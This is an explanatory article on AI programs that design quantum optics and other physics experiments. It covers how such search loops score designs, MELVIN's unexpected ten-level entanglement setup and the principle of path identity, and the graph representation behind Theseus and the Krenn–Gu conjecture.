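# Human objectives and the interpretation of unexpected AI-designed physics experiments

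## How an AI designs a physics experiment, and what people still decide

In an AI-designed physics experiment, a computer program determines how the parts are arranged. Physicists give the program a description of the available components and a goal in mathematical form. The program returns a design, or setup, that specifies which components to use, how to connect them and how to set each one. Since the 2010s, such programs have proposed arrangements of lasers, crystals, mirrors and detectors that specialists had not thought of. Some of these outperform the specialists' own designs, and some worked for reasons nobody could at first explain.

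Computers helped physicists design hardware well before that. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) recounts the history of the stellarator, a type of fusion reactor that holds hot gas in a ring with twisted magnetic fields. Interest faded because nobody could shape the fields precisely enough, but revived in the late 1980s, when computers became powerful enough to calculate the coils' shapes. The Wendelstein 7-X reactor in Greifswald, Germany, has 50 computer-designed superconducting coils. People had already decided what kind of machine they wanted, and the computer worked out its geometry. Newer programs also choose which parts to use and how to connect them.

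### The 2026 review in Nature

*Nature* published a review of this newer work, "Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence", on 2 September 2026. According to a Polish press report, KopalniaWiedzy.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja pomoże projektować eksperymenty naukowe?*, Jonathan Klimesch and Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen wrote it with Lukas Heinrich of the Technical University of Munich and an international group. The group includes Philipp Haslinger, who works on quantum technology and electron microscopy.

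Adrien (2026) reports in *L’IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues*, on the French site Techno-Science, that the review covers quantum optics, particle detectors, gravitational-wave detectors and antennas for neutrinos. In several of the projects the review surveys, the programs' designs match or beat specialists' designs, and laboratories have built some of them. The programs generally test designs in simulation, so "beat" often means a better predicted result, which a laboratory has yet to confirm.

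The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, an announcement of 3 September 2026, gives "a clear yes" to the question of whether a machine can take over devising experiments, but in its main example the program automated only one step. As a student in Vienna, Krenn described the available components mathematically and left a program running overnight, and it found a setup that the research group had been unable to find. The group had already chosen the quantum effects it wanted to demonstrate, and Krenn had chosen the parts.

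Press accounts differ slightly on how people and machines divide the work. According to Adrien, people currently choose the scientific question, set the material limits and decide how to measure the quality of a solution, and afterwards they have to understand why the machine's arrangement works. KopalniaWiedzy.pl reports that Krenn's team would like to build something close to a universal physics simulator, to which physicists could hand over part of the design work as they once handed over tedious calculation. People would keep the creative work of asking questions, choosing goals and interpreting solutions. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes people as still "doing a lot of baby-sitting".

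### The quantum physics that the cases need

Many of the designs come from quantum optics, where physicists experiment with single photons, the particles of light. Photons can differ in path, polarisation or the spatial shape of their waves, and physicists number the alternatives as levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. They write |0⟩ for a photon in level 0, and |00⟩ for two photons both in level 0.

A photon can also be in a superposition, a combination of several levels at once. Each level in the combination has an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the probability that a measurement will find the photon in that level. In the two-photon state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, both terms have amplitude 1/√2, so a measurement finds both photons in level 0 half the time and both in level 1 half the time. These photons are entangled, which means that neither has a definite state of its own and only a joint state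 describes the pair.

Amplitudes can be negative, which makes interference possible. If a result can come about in two ways, and nothing in the setup could reveal which way it happened, its probability is the square of the sum of the two amplitudes. Two amplitudes of 0.5 add to 1, so the probability is 1, while amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5 add to 0, so the result never occurs. Much of the skill in designing a quantum optics experiment is in arranging the paths so that unwanted results cancel.

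The usual photon sources are crystals that occasionally turn one photon from a laser into a pair. Experimenters can't control when this happens, and with several crystals, most runs produce the wrong number of photons or send them to the wrong places. Experimenters therefore use post-selection, which means they keep only the runs in which the detectors fired in a chosen pattern.

### The design loop

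The programs use very different methods, but most follow the same loop, which Krenn and colleagues described for quantum optics in 2020.

The design process begins with a parts list. One program's list contains ordinary laboratory components, namely beam splitters, phase shifters, wave plates, holograms and prisms. The program puts two pair-producing crystals on a virtual table and adds components from the list. Its search space is everything it could assemble this way. People can also add ready-made combinations of parts to the list. Including one of these, a known device that sorts photons by the symmetry of their wave shape, made one search about 25 times faster.

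A software simulator then predicts what the design would do if someone built it. In this example, it works out the quantum state of the photons by algebra. The method depends on this step because a program can try thousands of virtual setups in the time a person needs to align one real mirror. The search also depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator leaves out an imperfection, the search may return designs that the imperfection would ruin.

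Next the program scores the predicted result using an objective function, a formula that people write to represent their scientific goal. People also set constraints, which are limits on properties such as laser power, size or cost. They can enforce a constraint by leaving a component off the parts list, discarding designs that break the limit, or lowering those designs' scores.

The search method then picks the next candidate, and the loop repeats. Good programs avoid the full calculation where they can. For instance, to entangle photons from two separate pairs, a setup has to mix the pairs somewhere. The program can check this from the layout alone and discard any setup that doesn't mix them. When a design passes all the tests, the program reports it to the user, who checks it. Some programs also simplify the design and add it to the parts list, so later searches can use it as a single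 component.

The same scheme works for hardware much larger than an optical table. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes a software agent that proposes changes to the geometry and materials of particle detectors, and treats experimental design in general as a search constrained by physical law.

### A score worked by hand

Suppose that a physicist wants photon pairs in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and that a candidate design produces a|00⟩ + b|11⟩, where |a|² + |b|² = 1 because the probabilities must add up to one. The usual score is the fidelity, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how close the produced state is to the target. To calculate it, multiply the matching amplitudes of the two states, add the products and square the size of the sum:

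F = |a/√2 + b/√2|² = |a + b|²/2

A design that produces only |00⟩ has a = 1 and b = 0, and scores 0.5. A design with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 scores 1.4²/2 = 0.98. A score of 1 requires equal amplitudes.

A fidelity of 0.5 is odd for |00⟩, since its photons are not entangled. The formula does worse with the state where a = 1/√2 and b = −1/√2, which is exactly as entangled as the target but has a fidelity of 0. A single phase shifter could turn this state into a perfect solution by flipping the sign of one amplitude, but a program that ranks designs by this formula would put it at the bottom.

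Krenn and colleagues deal with the problem by accepting every state that simple operations on single photons can convert into the standard form of the target. Their example is a Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) state of three photons with three levels each. In a GHZ state, three or more particles are entangled so that a measurement finds them all in the same level. Even on conservative assumptions, freedom in the labels and signs gives the program more than 2 million times as many states to aim for. Also allowing unequal amplitudes, which filters can even out, raises the factor to more than 50 million. The search speeds up by less than this, because real components cannot reach all of those states. The gain comes entirely from a person's knowledge of which differences matter in a laboratory.

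### Settings, layouts and the size of the problem

The layout of a design is its choice of components and connections, not their settings. A program that only tunes settings works within a layout people have fixed. At the SIS18 accelerator in Darmstadt, Germany, one such algorithm found better settings for injecting the beam than earlier simulation studies had. According to Adrien, a program that searches over layouts also decides which elements to use, how to connect them and where to place them.

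Some programs both extend the setup and tune its settings. Krenn and colleagues describe one from the physicist Xue's group that starts with a single standard block containing eight adjustable settings. It tunes those, and if the result is still too far from the target, it adds another block and tunes again. For an experiment on copying quantum states, the program stopped at three blocks, with 24 settings in total, after half an hour on a notebook computer. The group built the setup and measured an average fidelity above 98 per cent.

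Choosing the layout freely is much harder because there are so many possibilities. A table with ten positions, each of which can hold any of twenty component types, allows 20¹⁰ layouts, or about 10¹³. A simulator that checks 1,000 layouts per second would need about 325 years to check them all. If each component also had just ten possible settings, the count would rise by another factor of 10¹⁰.

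Realistic cases are larger still. In an example from the same 2020 paper, photons travel along six paths. Two kinds of component join a pair of paths and have 30 possible placements each, while ten others sit on a single path and have six each, giving 120 options for every component added. A standard experiment with 15 components therefore has 120¹⁵ configurations, or about 10³¹. Checking them all at 1,000 per second would take tens of billions of times the age of the universe.

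### Ways to search

No program checks every layout, so each needs a rule for choosing which ones to try. The simplest is random search, in which the program assembles a layout at random, simulates it, and keeps it if it passes. A wider target shortens the search because more layouts are acceptable. If only one of the 10¹³ layouts above is acceptable, the program should expect to try around 10¹³ of them. If a million are acceptable, it needs about ten million tries, which takes under three hours at the same speed. Difficult problems still require a lot of computing time. *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (2020) reports that earlier searches took tens of thousands of processor-hours to find useful designs, and that the resulting sequences of components were far from optimal.

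Gradient descent uses the slope of the score to choose the next settings. Suppose one dial, θ, controls the photon source from the fidelity example, so that a = cos θ and b = sin θ. The fidelity is then (1 + sin 2θ)/2 and its slope is cos 2θ. At θ = 0 the fidelity is 0.5 and the slope is 1, so turning the dial up increases the fidelity. Moving the dial by half the slope, to 0.5, raises the fidelity to 0.92. The slope there is 0.54, so the dial next moves by 0.27, which raises the fidelity above 0.999. Random guessing might need hundreds of tries to get this close. The method is called "descent" because it is usually described as minimising an error, which here is 1 minus the fidelity. With many dials, the program calculates all the slopes and moves every dial at once.

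Gradient-based optimization can settle on a design that is better than similar designs but not the best overall. It also needs quantities that vary smoothly, whereas the choice between a mirror and a crystal is discrete. One way to handle discrete choices is to begin with a dense network of possible connections, adjust their strengths by gradient descent and prune the network until a single layout remains. *Bottom-Up Design of Quantum Optical Experiments Using Discrete Generative Models* (Huidobro-Meezs, Paiva-Ortega and Vargas-Hernández, 2026) instead presents Grinch, a program that builds layouts from the bottom up and learns from fidelity-based rewards which ones to propose.

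Evolutionary search imitates natural selection. The program assembles a population of random designs, scores them, keeps the best and makes altered copies, perhaps with one component swapped and one setting slightly changed, which it then scores in turn. It doesn't need the slope of the score, so it can change layout and settings together. The researcher Knott applied this method to quantum metrology, the use of quantum states for precise measurement, in a program named Tachikoma. Tachikoma scored each design by how precisely its light could measure a phase (the position of a wave within its cycle) for a given average number of photons. By the program's own calculation, several of its designs more than doubled the precision of the best practical state then known.

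The choice of method also affects how easily people can understand the results. Krenn and colleagues argue that searching over discrete parts tends to produce designs people can follow, because the quantum states usually have only a few terms and their probabilities are simple fractions. A design that depends on finely tuned decimal values for two dozen settings is much harder to follow.

### What fidelity leaves out

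When experimenters use post-selection, the fidelity score doesn't measure how often a design produces a usable result. One design might produce a|00⟩ + b|11⟩ with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 on every run. A second might produce the same two terms with amplitudes of only 0.008 and 0.006, along with other results that the experimenters discard. The chance of a usable run in the second design is 0.008² + 0.006², or 1 in 10,000. The experimenters then rescale the remaining amplitudes and get 0.8 and 0.6 again. Both designs have a fidelity of 0.98, although the first delivers photon pairs 10,000 times as often.

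The production rate can determine whether an experiment takes a minute or a week. Huidobro-Meezs and colleagues derived formulas that relate fidelity to production rate for families of designs that started from Grinch's layouts. They also found targets that their type of setup cannot produce exactly but can approximate as closely as one likes. For those targets, someone has to decide how close an approximation is acceptable.

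Adding the rate to the score would be easy, but people would still have to decide how much fidelity to give up for a source that is twice as fast. That depends on what the photons are for. A test of fundamental physics might need the purest state available, whereas a communication device might need more photons per second. Choosing the score is therefore a scientific decision, and it becomes harder when a design has to serve several goals at once, as large detectors do.

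### The decisions that people make

"Choosing the goal" therefore covers more than one act. In the loop as it stands, people make six separate decisions:

1. which question the experiment should answer;
2. which parts the program may use, and what it may change about them;
3. which formula scores a design;
4. which limits every design must respect;
5. when a design is good enough to accept;
6. why the design works.

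The parts list determines what the program can discover, although compiling it is sometimes clerical work. In large experiments, people usually finish the hardware before they develop and tune the software that processes its data. *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (2026) treats hardware and software as a single set of variables to optimise jointly, which allows combinations that the usual sequence rules out before any search begins.

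A design's usefulness outside the computer depends on the limits set for it. Adrien points out that an arrangement can be excellent on paper but have little value if nobody can make it or if it is too sensitive to real imperfections. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) reports designs that outperform planned next-generation detectors "under realistic experimental constraints". A claim to have beaten human designers means little without that qualification, so it matters who decided what was realistic.

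People also use judgement, not just the score, when deciding which designs to accept. Krenn and colleagues describe a search for a quantum logic gate, an operation in which the level of one photon controls what happens to another. The researchers deliberately made the test loose enough to let through setups that were not proper gates. Experience had shown that a person can often repair a near miss. The first success came only after many attempts with different objective functions, which the researchers revised in response to what the machine returned.

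Interpretation, which means working out why a design succeeds in terms that let people predict or build other designs, varies most from case to case. According to KopalniaWiedzy.pl, a quick analysis is sometimes enough, while at other times a longer one confirms that the experiment should work but gives no simple explanation of why. A design can therefore be useful before anyone understands it. In a 2020 paper, Krenn and colleagues graded design programs on both use and understanding. The lowest grade goes to programs that have only rediscovered known solutions, and the next to programs that have solved open problems. Programs rank higher if someone has built their solutions or if the solutions have led people to a new idea, and the top grade requires both. Krenn and colleagues gave the top grade only to their own approach. Knott's evolutionary search had solved open problems, but nobody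 had yet built its designs, and the researchers who extended it ended their paper by asking why these particular arrangements still performed well when photons were lost.

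## MELVIN's rare solution and the principle of path identity

Krenn and colleagues gave their top grade to a program called MELVIN. In Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* (2021), Krenn describes writing it in Vienna after a group of three experimentalists and one theorist had failed to design an experiment by hand.

In late 2013 the group wanted to produce a GHZ state of three photons with three levels each:

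(|000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩)/√3

Physicists already had a simple method for making GHZ states with two levels. It starts with two pairs of polarisation-entangled photons. One photon from each pair enters a beam splitter that transmits horizontally polarised light and reflects vertically polarised light. The two detectors behind the beam splitter can both fire only if these two photons have the same polarisation. In the runs where all four detectors fire, the photons are therefore all horizontal or all vertical, which makes a GHZ state. Nobody had a comparable method for three levels. The group spent weeks sketching setups on blackboards and calculating what each would produce, but none produced the target state.

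Krenn first automated only the calculation, with a program that worked out a given setup's output. He then extended it to assemble the setups as well. According to the University of Vienna, the programming took a few hours. Krenn and colleagues put the search at about five hours on one processor core.

### How MELVIN searched

*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes the program in detail. The program numbers a photon's levels by orbital angular momentum, a whole number that measures how the light wave twists around its direction of travel. Each search for entangled states starts with two crystals. In the simplest case, each crystal emits photon pairs in a superposition of three terms, with twists (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so each pair is entangled in three levels.

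MELVIN places components at random on six paths, four of which carry photons from the crystals while two start empty. The components include holograms that add a fixed amount of twist and parity sorters that separate odd twists from even ones. Experimenters use one of the four photons as a trigger, and detecting it in a chosen state signals that the other three are ready. The setup allows about 10¹⁵ possible configurations. The textbook *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes the method as "heavily based on random search".

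To simulate a setup, the program applies one replacement rule per component. If a[ℓ] stands for a photon in path a with twist ℓ, the rule for a beam splitter between paths a and b is:

a[ℓ] → (b[ℓ] + i·a[−ℓ])/√2

b[ℓ] → (a[ℓ] + i·b[−ℓ])/√2

The photon either crosses to the other path or reflects, and reflection reverses its twist and multiplies its amplitude by i, the square root of −1. Suppose that one photon enters on each side, in the state a[3]·b[−3]. Applying the rule gives:

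½(b[3] + i·a[−3])(a[−3] + i·b[3])

When this is multiplied out, the two terms with one photon in each path are a[−3]b[3] and i²·a[−3]b[3]. Since i² = −1, they cancel. Only a[−3]² and b[3]² remain, so the photons always leave along the same path. This is the Hong–Ou–Mandel effect, a well-known quantum interference effect. Nobody has to program it in separately, because it follows from the algebra, as do effects that the programmers haven't thought of.

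The researchers had MELVIN report any three-photon state in which all three photons were entangled and the entanglement was maximal, not only the GHZ state. Their test used the Schmidt-rank vector, which lists, for each photon, the number of levels in which it is entangled with the other two. The three-level GHZ state has the vector (3,3,3), while the state ½(|000⟩ + |101⟩ + |210⟩ + |311⟩) has (4,2,2) because the first photon uses four levels and the others use two each. In about 150 hours on a notebook computer, MELVIN found 51 experiments for states with different kinds of entanglement, including the first feasible design for a three-level GHZ state.

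Krenn and colleagues measured how much MELVIN benefits from storing successful setups in its toolbox as new components. They used a second task, finding setups that move a photon through a closed cycle of levels, such as 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1. Without storage, MELVIN found no three-step or eight-step cycle in 250 hours. In ten runs with storage, each starting from the original toolbox, it found three-step cycles in 90 minutes on average and eight-step cycles in three and a half hours.

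### Reading the GHZ design

People could figure out how the GHZ design works, although Krenn and colleagues call the techniques in MELVIN's experiments unfamiliar and hard to grasp intuitively. Two photon pairs, each with one even-twist term and two odd-twist terms, give nine combinations. A parity sorter removes the combinations in which one pair is even and the other odd, leaving 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Detecting the trigger photon in a superposition of twists 0 and 1 reduces the state further, leaving two of the remaining photons with three levels and the third with only two. To supply the missing level, the design shifts the trigger photon's twist by −2 and mixes it with another photon at a beam splitter before detection, which removes the information about which crystal each came from. *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017) reports that the experiment produced the first GHZ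 state with three levels for each of three photons.

The researchers also noticed that in 50 of the 51 experiments, one of the four paths from the crystals never mixes with any other. The separate path helps because one crystal sometimes emits two pairs of photons while the other emits none. If the path carries photons only from the second crystal, a double emission from the first crystal sends no photon to that path's detector. A double emission from the second crystal puts two photons in that path, and the other two photons can't trigger the three remaining detectors. Post-selection therefore discards both cases.

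### Ten levels where nine seemed to be the limit

The more surprising design came from a longer search. Krenn again gave MELVIN two crystals that each emit pairs entangled in three levels, and expected entanglement in at most 3 × 3 = 9 levels. Krenn and colleagues report that after about 50,000 processor-hours the program had produced states with 21 different Schmidt-rank vectors. Twenty were within this limit, but one described a photon entangled in ten levels.

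Krenn remembers sitting in a Viennese café with the printouts in early 2016. He told Scientific American that his first thought was, "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist."

An appendix to *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) explains how the solution was possible. The limit of nine assumes that each crystal emits one pair. The unusual design also uses the runs in which the first crystal emits two pairs, and those in which the second does. All three possibilities lead to the same four detectors, and nothing reveals which one occurred, so their amplitudes combine in a single superposition. Two pairs from the same crystal can have six different combinations of terms, so the three possibilities together offer 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 combinations before post-selection, instead of nine. Almost all of MELVIN's earlier designs had discarded double emissions.

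Its layout was also odd, with the crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits a path in two and recombines the parts. Experimenters would normally put them at the start of the setup. After much effort, Krenn saw that this layout was equivalent to having more than two crystals whose output paths overlap. Physicists had built simpler arrangements of that kind in the early 1990s.

### Where the idea came from

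Hochrainer, Lahiri and colleagues (2021), in *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity*, trace the history. In 1991 Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel at the University of Rochester set up two crystals and a laser weak enough that usually at most one of them emitted a pair. The first crystal emits into paths a and b, the second into c and d. Following a suggestion by Zhe-Yu Ou, they sent path b through the second crystal and aligned it exactly with path d. This is path identity: photons from different sources share a path, so no detector can tell which source emitted them. The state becomes

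(|a⟩ + |c⟩)|d⟩/√2

One photon is certainly in path d, and its partner is in a superposition of paths a and c. If the experimenters put a phase shifter in path b between the crystals, it changes the interference between a and c, even though the photons they detect there never passed through it. If they block path b, the interference disappears, because the presence or absence of a photon in d would now reveal which crystal produced the pair.

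Zeilinger's group went further in 1994 and overlapped both photons' paths. Herzog, Rarity and colleagues, in *Frustrated two-photon creation via interference*, used mirrors to make two possible ways of creating the same pair interfere. The version with two crystals is easier to calculate. Suppose that each crystal alone produces 1,000 pairs per second. The rate is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so each crystal contributes an amplitude of √1,000, or about 31.6. If the two contributions are in phase, the amplitudes add to 63.2, and 63.2² is 4,000 pairs per second. If they are exactly out of phase, the amplitudes cancel and no pairs appear at all. For a phase difference φ, the rate is

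R = 1,000 × |1 + e^{iφ}|² = 2,000 × (1 + cos φ)

Averaged over all phases, this is 2,000, the number that two independent crystals would produce.

Some papers give the gain as a factor of two instead of four. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On-chip quantum interference between the origins of a multi-photon state*, start from an amplitude of 1/√2 for each crystal, as if the two crystals shared a fixed laser power. Each crystal would then produce 500 pairs alone, and the two in phase would produce 2,000. That is twice what one crystal would produce with the whole laser, but still four times what either crystal would produce alone with its half.

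A third early proposal came closest to what MELVIN found. In 1992 Lucien Hardy proposed changing the photons' polarisation between the crystals, so that a pair from one crystal is horizontally polarised and a pair from the other is vertically polarised. Since nobody can tell which crystal produced the pair, the result is the entangled state (|HH⟩ + |VV⟩)/√2. Sources of this type became standard, and physicists later used them to entangle as many as twelve photons. Hochrainer and colleagues note that 25 years passed before anyone extended the idea to many levels and many photons.

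### From one design to a general method

The Vienna researchers found the principle by using MELVIN again. Once they understood the ten-level design, they explicitly allowed the program to overlap the output paths of several crystals and removed most of the other components it could use. It still found states with many levels, using only crystals and components that shift the level. They then restricted it to two levels of polarisation and took away the trigger photon. It still found a solution, which was simple enough for the researchers to see the principle and generalise it.

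The simplest new case has four crystals and four paths, a to d. Two crystals emit horizontally polarised pairs, one into paths a and c and the other into b and d. The other two emit vertically polarised pairs, into a and b and into c and d. The laser is weak enough that more than two pairs rarely appear. If the a–c crystal and the a–b crystal fire together, path a gets two photons and path d gets none, so post-selection discards the run. All four detectors can fire only if both horizontal crystals fire or both vertical ones do:

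(|HHHH⟩ + |VVVV⟩)/√2

This is a four-photon GHZ state, although none of the pairs was initially entangled. Adding a third layer of two crystals, with holograms between the layers to raise the photons' level, gives (|0000⟩ + |1111⟩ + |2222⟩)/√3.

For two levels, the new method is no more efficient than the old one, which uses a beam splitter. For three levels, Hochrainer and colleagues calculate a twentyfold improvement, because the design that MELVIN first found succeeds in only about 5 per cent of four-photon events. They estimate that a two-week measurement would take less than a day. The new method is difficult in practice because photons from different crystals must be indistinguishable in every respect. In an early test with three crystals and two photons, experimenters reached fidelities of 85 to 90 per cent.

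The physicists' generalisation also went too far in one respect. Krenn and colleagues proposed making a five-level GHZ state of six photons with 15 crystals in five layers of three. That layout has a crystal for every pair of paths, and six paths can be divided into three pairs in 15 ways. All six detectors can therefore fire together in 15 ways, but the proposal counts only five. Physicists later began drawing experiments as graphs, which let them prove that, without additional tools, this type of setup cannot make GHZ states with more than two levels, except for a four-photon state with three levels.

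### Four photon sources on one chip

The four-crystal arrangement also suggested a new kind of interference. If all four crystals emit photons with the same polarisation, the two ways of setting off all four detectors produce the same state, so their amplitudes add. A phase shifter can then make the amplitudes cancel, so that the four detectors never all fire together, although each crystal still emits pairs at its usual rate.

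A team led from the University of Science and Technology of China, Feng and colleagues, including Krenn, built this experiment on a silicon chip. Each of the four sources is a spiral channel 5 millimetres long, in which two laser photons occasionally turn into a pair with slightly different wavelengths. Photons from the first two sources pass through an interferometer that swaps one photon from each pair, and then through the other two sources. Small heaters on the chip adjust the phases.

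Steinberg, a physicist at the University of Toronto who took no part in the work, told Scientific American that a version on an optical table would need about a square metre of precisely aligned components. A drift of a thousandth of a hair's width in one of them could ruin the measurement. The run on the chip lasted more than 16 hours, at 30 minutes per data point, because the team kept the laser weak. At the lowest power, each source had a probability of about 0.01 of emitting a pair per pulse, so two particular sources fired together about once in 10,000 pulses, and the detectors missed some of those events. More power would have made these events more frequent but also produced more unwanted extra pairs.

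The team measured the strength of the interference by its visibility, the difference between the highest and lowest counts divided by their sum. Perfect cancellation would give 100 per cent. The visibility was about 67 to 71 per cent at the higher laser power and 78.3 per cent at the lower power, where the highest count was about eight times the lowest. The team had estimated that its equipment could reach at most 84 per cent. The pair counts stayed nearly flat. One combination of detectors varied with a visibility of 16.4 per cent, which the team attributes to imperfect filtering, but this is far too small to explain the four-photon result.

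When the phase is set for cancellation, an observer who sees a pair at one two-detector station can infer that no pair has arrived at the other, although both emissions are random. Feng and colleagues left a test with widely separated sources to future work. *Multiphoton non-local quantum interference controlled by an undetected photon* (2021) reports a second experiment with four sources, in which changing the phase of one undetected photon altered how often the other three arrived together.

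### What the program did and what people did

MELVIN contributed a layout that passed the test, with the crystals inside an interferometer. The rules permitted that arrangement, but nobody had asked for it. The program's output included the setup and the state it would produce, but no explanation of why the setup worked or where else it might work. People had written the parts list and the broad test, and the design stood out only because they had expected a limit of nine levels. Afterwards they ruled out a bug, recognised the connection to the experiments of the 1990s, chose the restrictions for the later runs and stated the general principle.

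Krenn and colleagues also write that the 1991 technique was unknown to them before the discovery. That may be true of Krenn, but it seems unlikely of Zeilinger, who had co-authored the 1994 experiment and a 2014 imaging experiment based on the 1991 one. It seems more likely that nobody in the group had connected the technique with entanglement in many levels. The program gave them an example that combined two things they could have known separately, rather than a fact they had forgotten.

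The discovery also depended on the choice to include runs in which one crystal emits twice in MELVIN's simulator. *Active learning machine learns to create new quantum experiments* (Melnikov, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues, 2017) later described a program that learns from rewards which component to place next and that found significantly more new experiments than automated random search. But its simulation started with exactly one pair from each crystal. This is a reasonable simplification, but it leaves out the double emissions on which the ten-level design depends, so a better search method would not have helped to find that design.

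Physicists outside the project read the episode differently. Steinberg called it a generalisation that, to his knowledge, "no human dreamed up in the intervening decades and might never have done". The claim that no one had thought of it is well supported, since specialists had used Hardy's two-photon source for two decades without extending it in this way. His suggestion that no one might ever have done so is a guess. Interest in the 1991 experiment had revived in 2014, partly in Zeilinger's own group, and someone there might have made the connection within a few years.

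Eric Cavalcanti of Griffith University in Australia was more cautious. He said that some solutions may look creative to the scientist who interprets them, but that such programs were still far from having truly new ideas or concepts, although he expected that they would one day. Steinberg agreed that for the time being they were "just amazing tools". Cavalcanti's description fits MELVIN, which produced an instance of path identity that people then turned into a concept. The program's part still mattered, because the people had been unable to find the instance themselves. Krenn's group could need days or weeks to understand one of MELVIN's designs, and the group's next program, Theseus, was meant to produce designs that people could read much faster.

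## Theseus: experiments drawn as graphs that people can read

While trying to explain MELVIN's output, the Vienna group also found a new way to write experiments down. The University of Vienna's announcement *Hidden bridge between quantum experiments and graph theory uncovered using Melvin* (2017) recounts that the researchers were analysing one of the program's puzzling solutions when they came across a sequence of numbers known from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. The sequence was probably 3, 15, 105 and so on, which counts the ways to divide four, six or eight objects into pairs. A graph, in this sense, is a set of points called vertices, with lines called edges that each join two of them.

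### From crystals to edges

*Quantum Experiments and Graphs* (Krenn, Gu and Zeilinger, 2017) showed how to draw an experiment as a graph. Each photon path becomes a vertex, and each crystal that can emit a pair of photons into two paths becomes an edge between those two vertices. Later papers gave each edge a weight, the amplitude for emitting that pair, and allowed its two ends to have different colours, because the two photons can be in different levels.

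| In the experiment | In the graph |
|---|---|
| Photon path leading to a detector | Vertex |
| Source that can emit a pair into two paths | Edge |
| Level of each photon in the pair | Colour at each end of the edge |
| Amplitude for emitting the pair | Weight of the edge |
| Run in which every detector receives one photon | Perfect matching |

A perfect matching is a set of edges that touches every vertex exactly once. It corresponds to a successful run, in which every path gets one photon. Each source that fires puts one photon in each of two paths, so the sources that fire must divide the paths into pairs.

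The weight of a matching is the product of its edges' weights. If several matchings give the photons the same levels, their weights add up to a single amplitude.

Take four paths, a to d, and six crystals. The a–b and c–d crystals emit in level 0, a–c and b–d in level 1, and a–d and b–c in level 2. Every edge has weight 1. Four vertices can form pairs in three ways, so the amplitude of any term in the final state is

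w = W(ab)·W(cd) + W(ac)·W(bd) + W(ad)·W(bc)

Each W is the weight of the edge with the levels that the term requires, or 0 if there is no such edge. For |0000⟩ the sum is 1 + 0 + 0, for |1111⟩ it is 0 + 1 + 0, and for |2222⟩ it is 0 + 0 + 1. For |0011⟩ the a–b edge is available in level 0, but the c–d edge isn't available in level 1, so the first product is 0, and so are the other two. Of the 81 possible terms, 78 vanish in this way. The remaining three give the GHZ state

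(|0000⟩ + |1111⟩ + |2222⟩)/√3

### Why six photons are harder

The obvious extension to six photons uses six paths and nine crystals, three for each level. One arrangement is:

- level 0: a–b, c–d, e–f
- level 1: a–c, b–e, d–f
- level 2: a–e, b–d, c–f

Each level forms a perfect matching, as before. But the edges e–f, a–c and b–d, one from each level, also touch every path once. If these three crystals fire, all six detectors register a photon, and post-selection keeps the run. The state is therefore

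½(|000000⟩ + |111111⟩ + |222222⟩ + |121200⟩)

Krenn and colleagues call the last term a "Maverick". It lowers the fidelity to 0.75, because only three of the four equally likely terms belong to the GHZ state. Adding levels makes the problem worse. Four levels produce eight terms, half of them unwanted. Maverick terms also spoil the group's earlier proposal for a five-level state.

No choice of edges solves the problem if all the weights are positive. Krenn asked the question on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, and Ilya Bogdanov answered it in 2017. Positive weights can't cancel, so a graph for a GHZ state can't contain a matching of mixed colours. A red matching and a green matching together form closed loops in which the two colours alternate. If there were two or more loops, combining the red edges from one with the green edges from the others would give a mixed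 matching. The two colours must therefore form a single loop through all the vertices.

If a blue matching is added and one of its edges leaves an even number of vertices on each side of the loop, loop edges can pair them all up, which again gives a mixed matching. If every blue edge leaves an odd number on each side, two blue edges from neighbouring vertices cross, and loop edges can pair up the remaining vertices to give a mixed matching. The only exception is a graph with four vertices, where the two crossing edges touch every vertex and so form a matching that is entirely blue. With positive weights, four photons can therefore have up to three levels, and six or more photons can have only two.

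### The Krenn–Gu conjecture

Bogdanov's argument no longer works if weights can be negative or complex, since unwanted matchings might then cancel. *Connectivity Bounds for GHZ Graphs* (Chandran and Gajjala, 2026) gives an example with six paths. One edge puts the photons in paths 2 and 3 in level 1, and the other four paths can form pairs in level 0 in two ways. Combined with that edge, each way gives a matching that produces the unwanted term |011000⟩, but the weights of the two matchings cancel, and the experiment yields a perfect two-level GHZ state.

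In *Questions on the Structure of Perfect Matchings inspired by Quantum Physics*, Krenn, Gu and Soltész (2019) asked mathematicians whether such cancellations could produce a state beyond Bogdanov's limit. Krenn and Gu conjectured that this is impossible. For six photons with three levels each, the question is whether 729 equations in 135 unknown weights have a common solution. Each equation contains 15 products of three weights.

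The conjecture concerns experiments without extra photons. A six-photon, three-level GHZ state is possible with four additional trigger photons. The design merges two copies of the four-photon graph and uses complex weights to cancel the unwanted terms.

For years mathematicians could prove only special cases. *Krenn-Gu conjecture for sparse graphs* (2024) proves the conjecture for graphs in which every vertex has exactly three edges, and for graphs that can be disconnected by removing at most two vertices. In February 2026 Krenn began to translate the conjecture into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Krenn told Lean users that nobody had settled any case with at least six photons and three levels (*Existence of monochromatic quantum graphs*, 2026). A library of formal problems then listed many of these cases separately (Google DeepMind, *Monochromatic quantum graphs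 (inherited vertex colorings)*).

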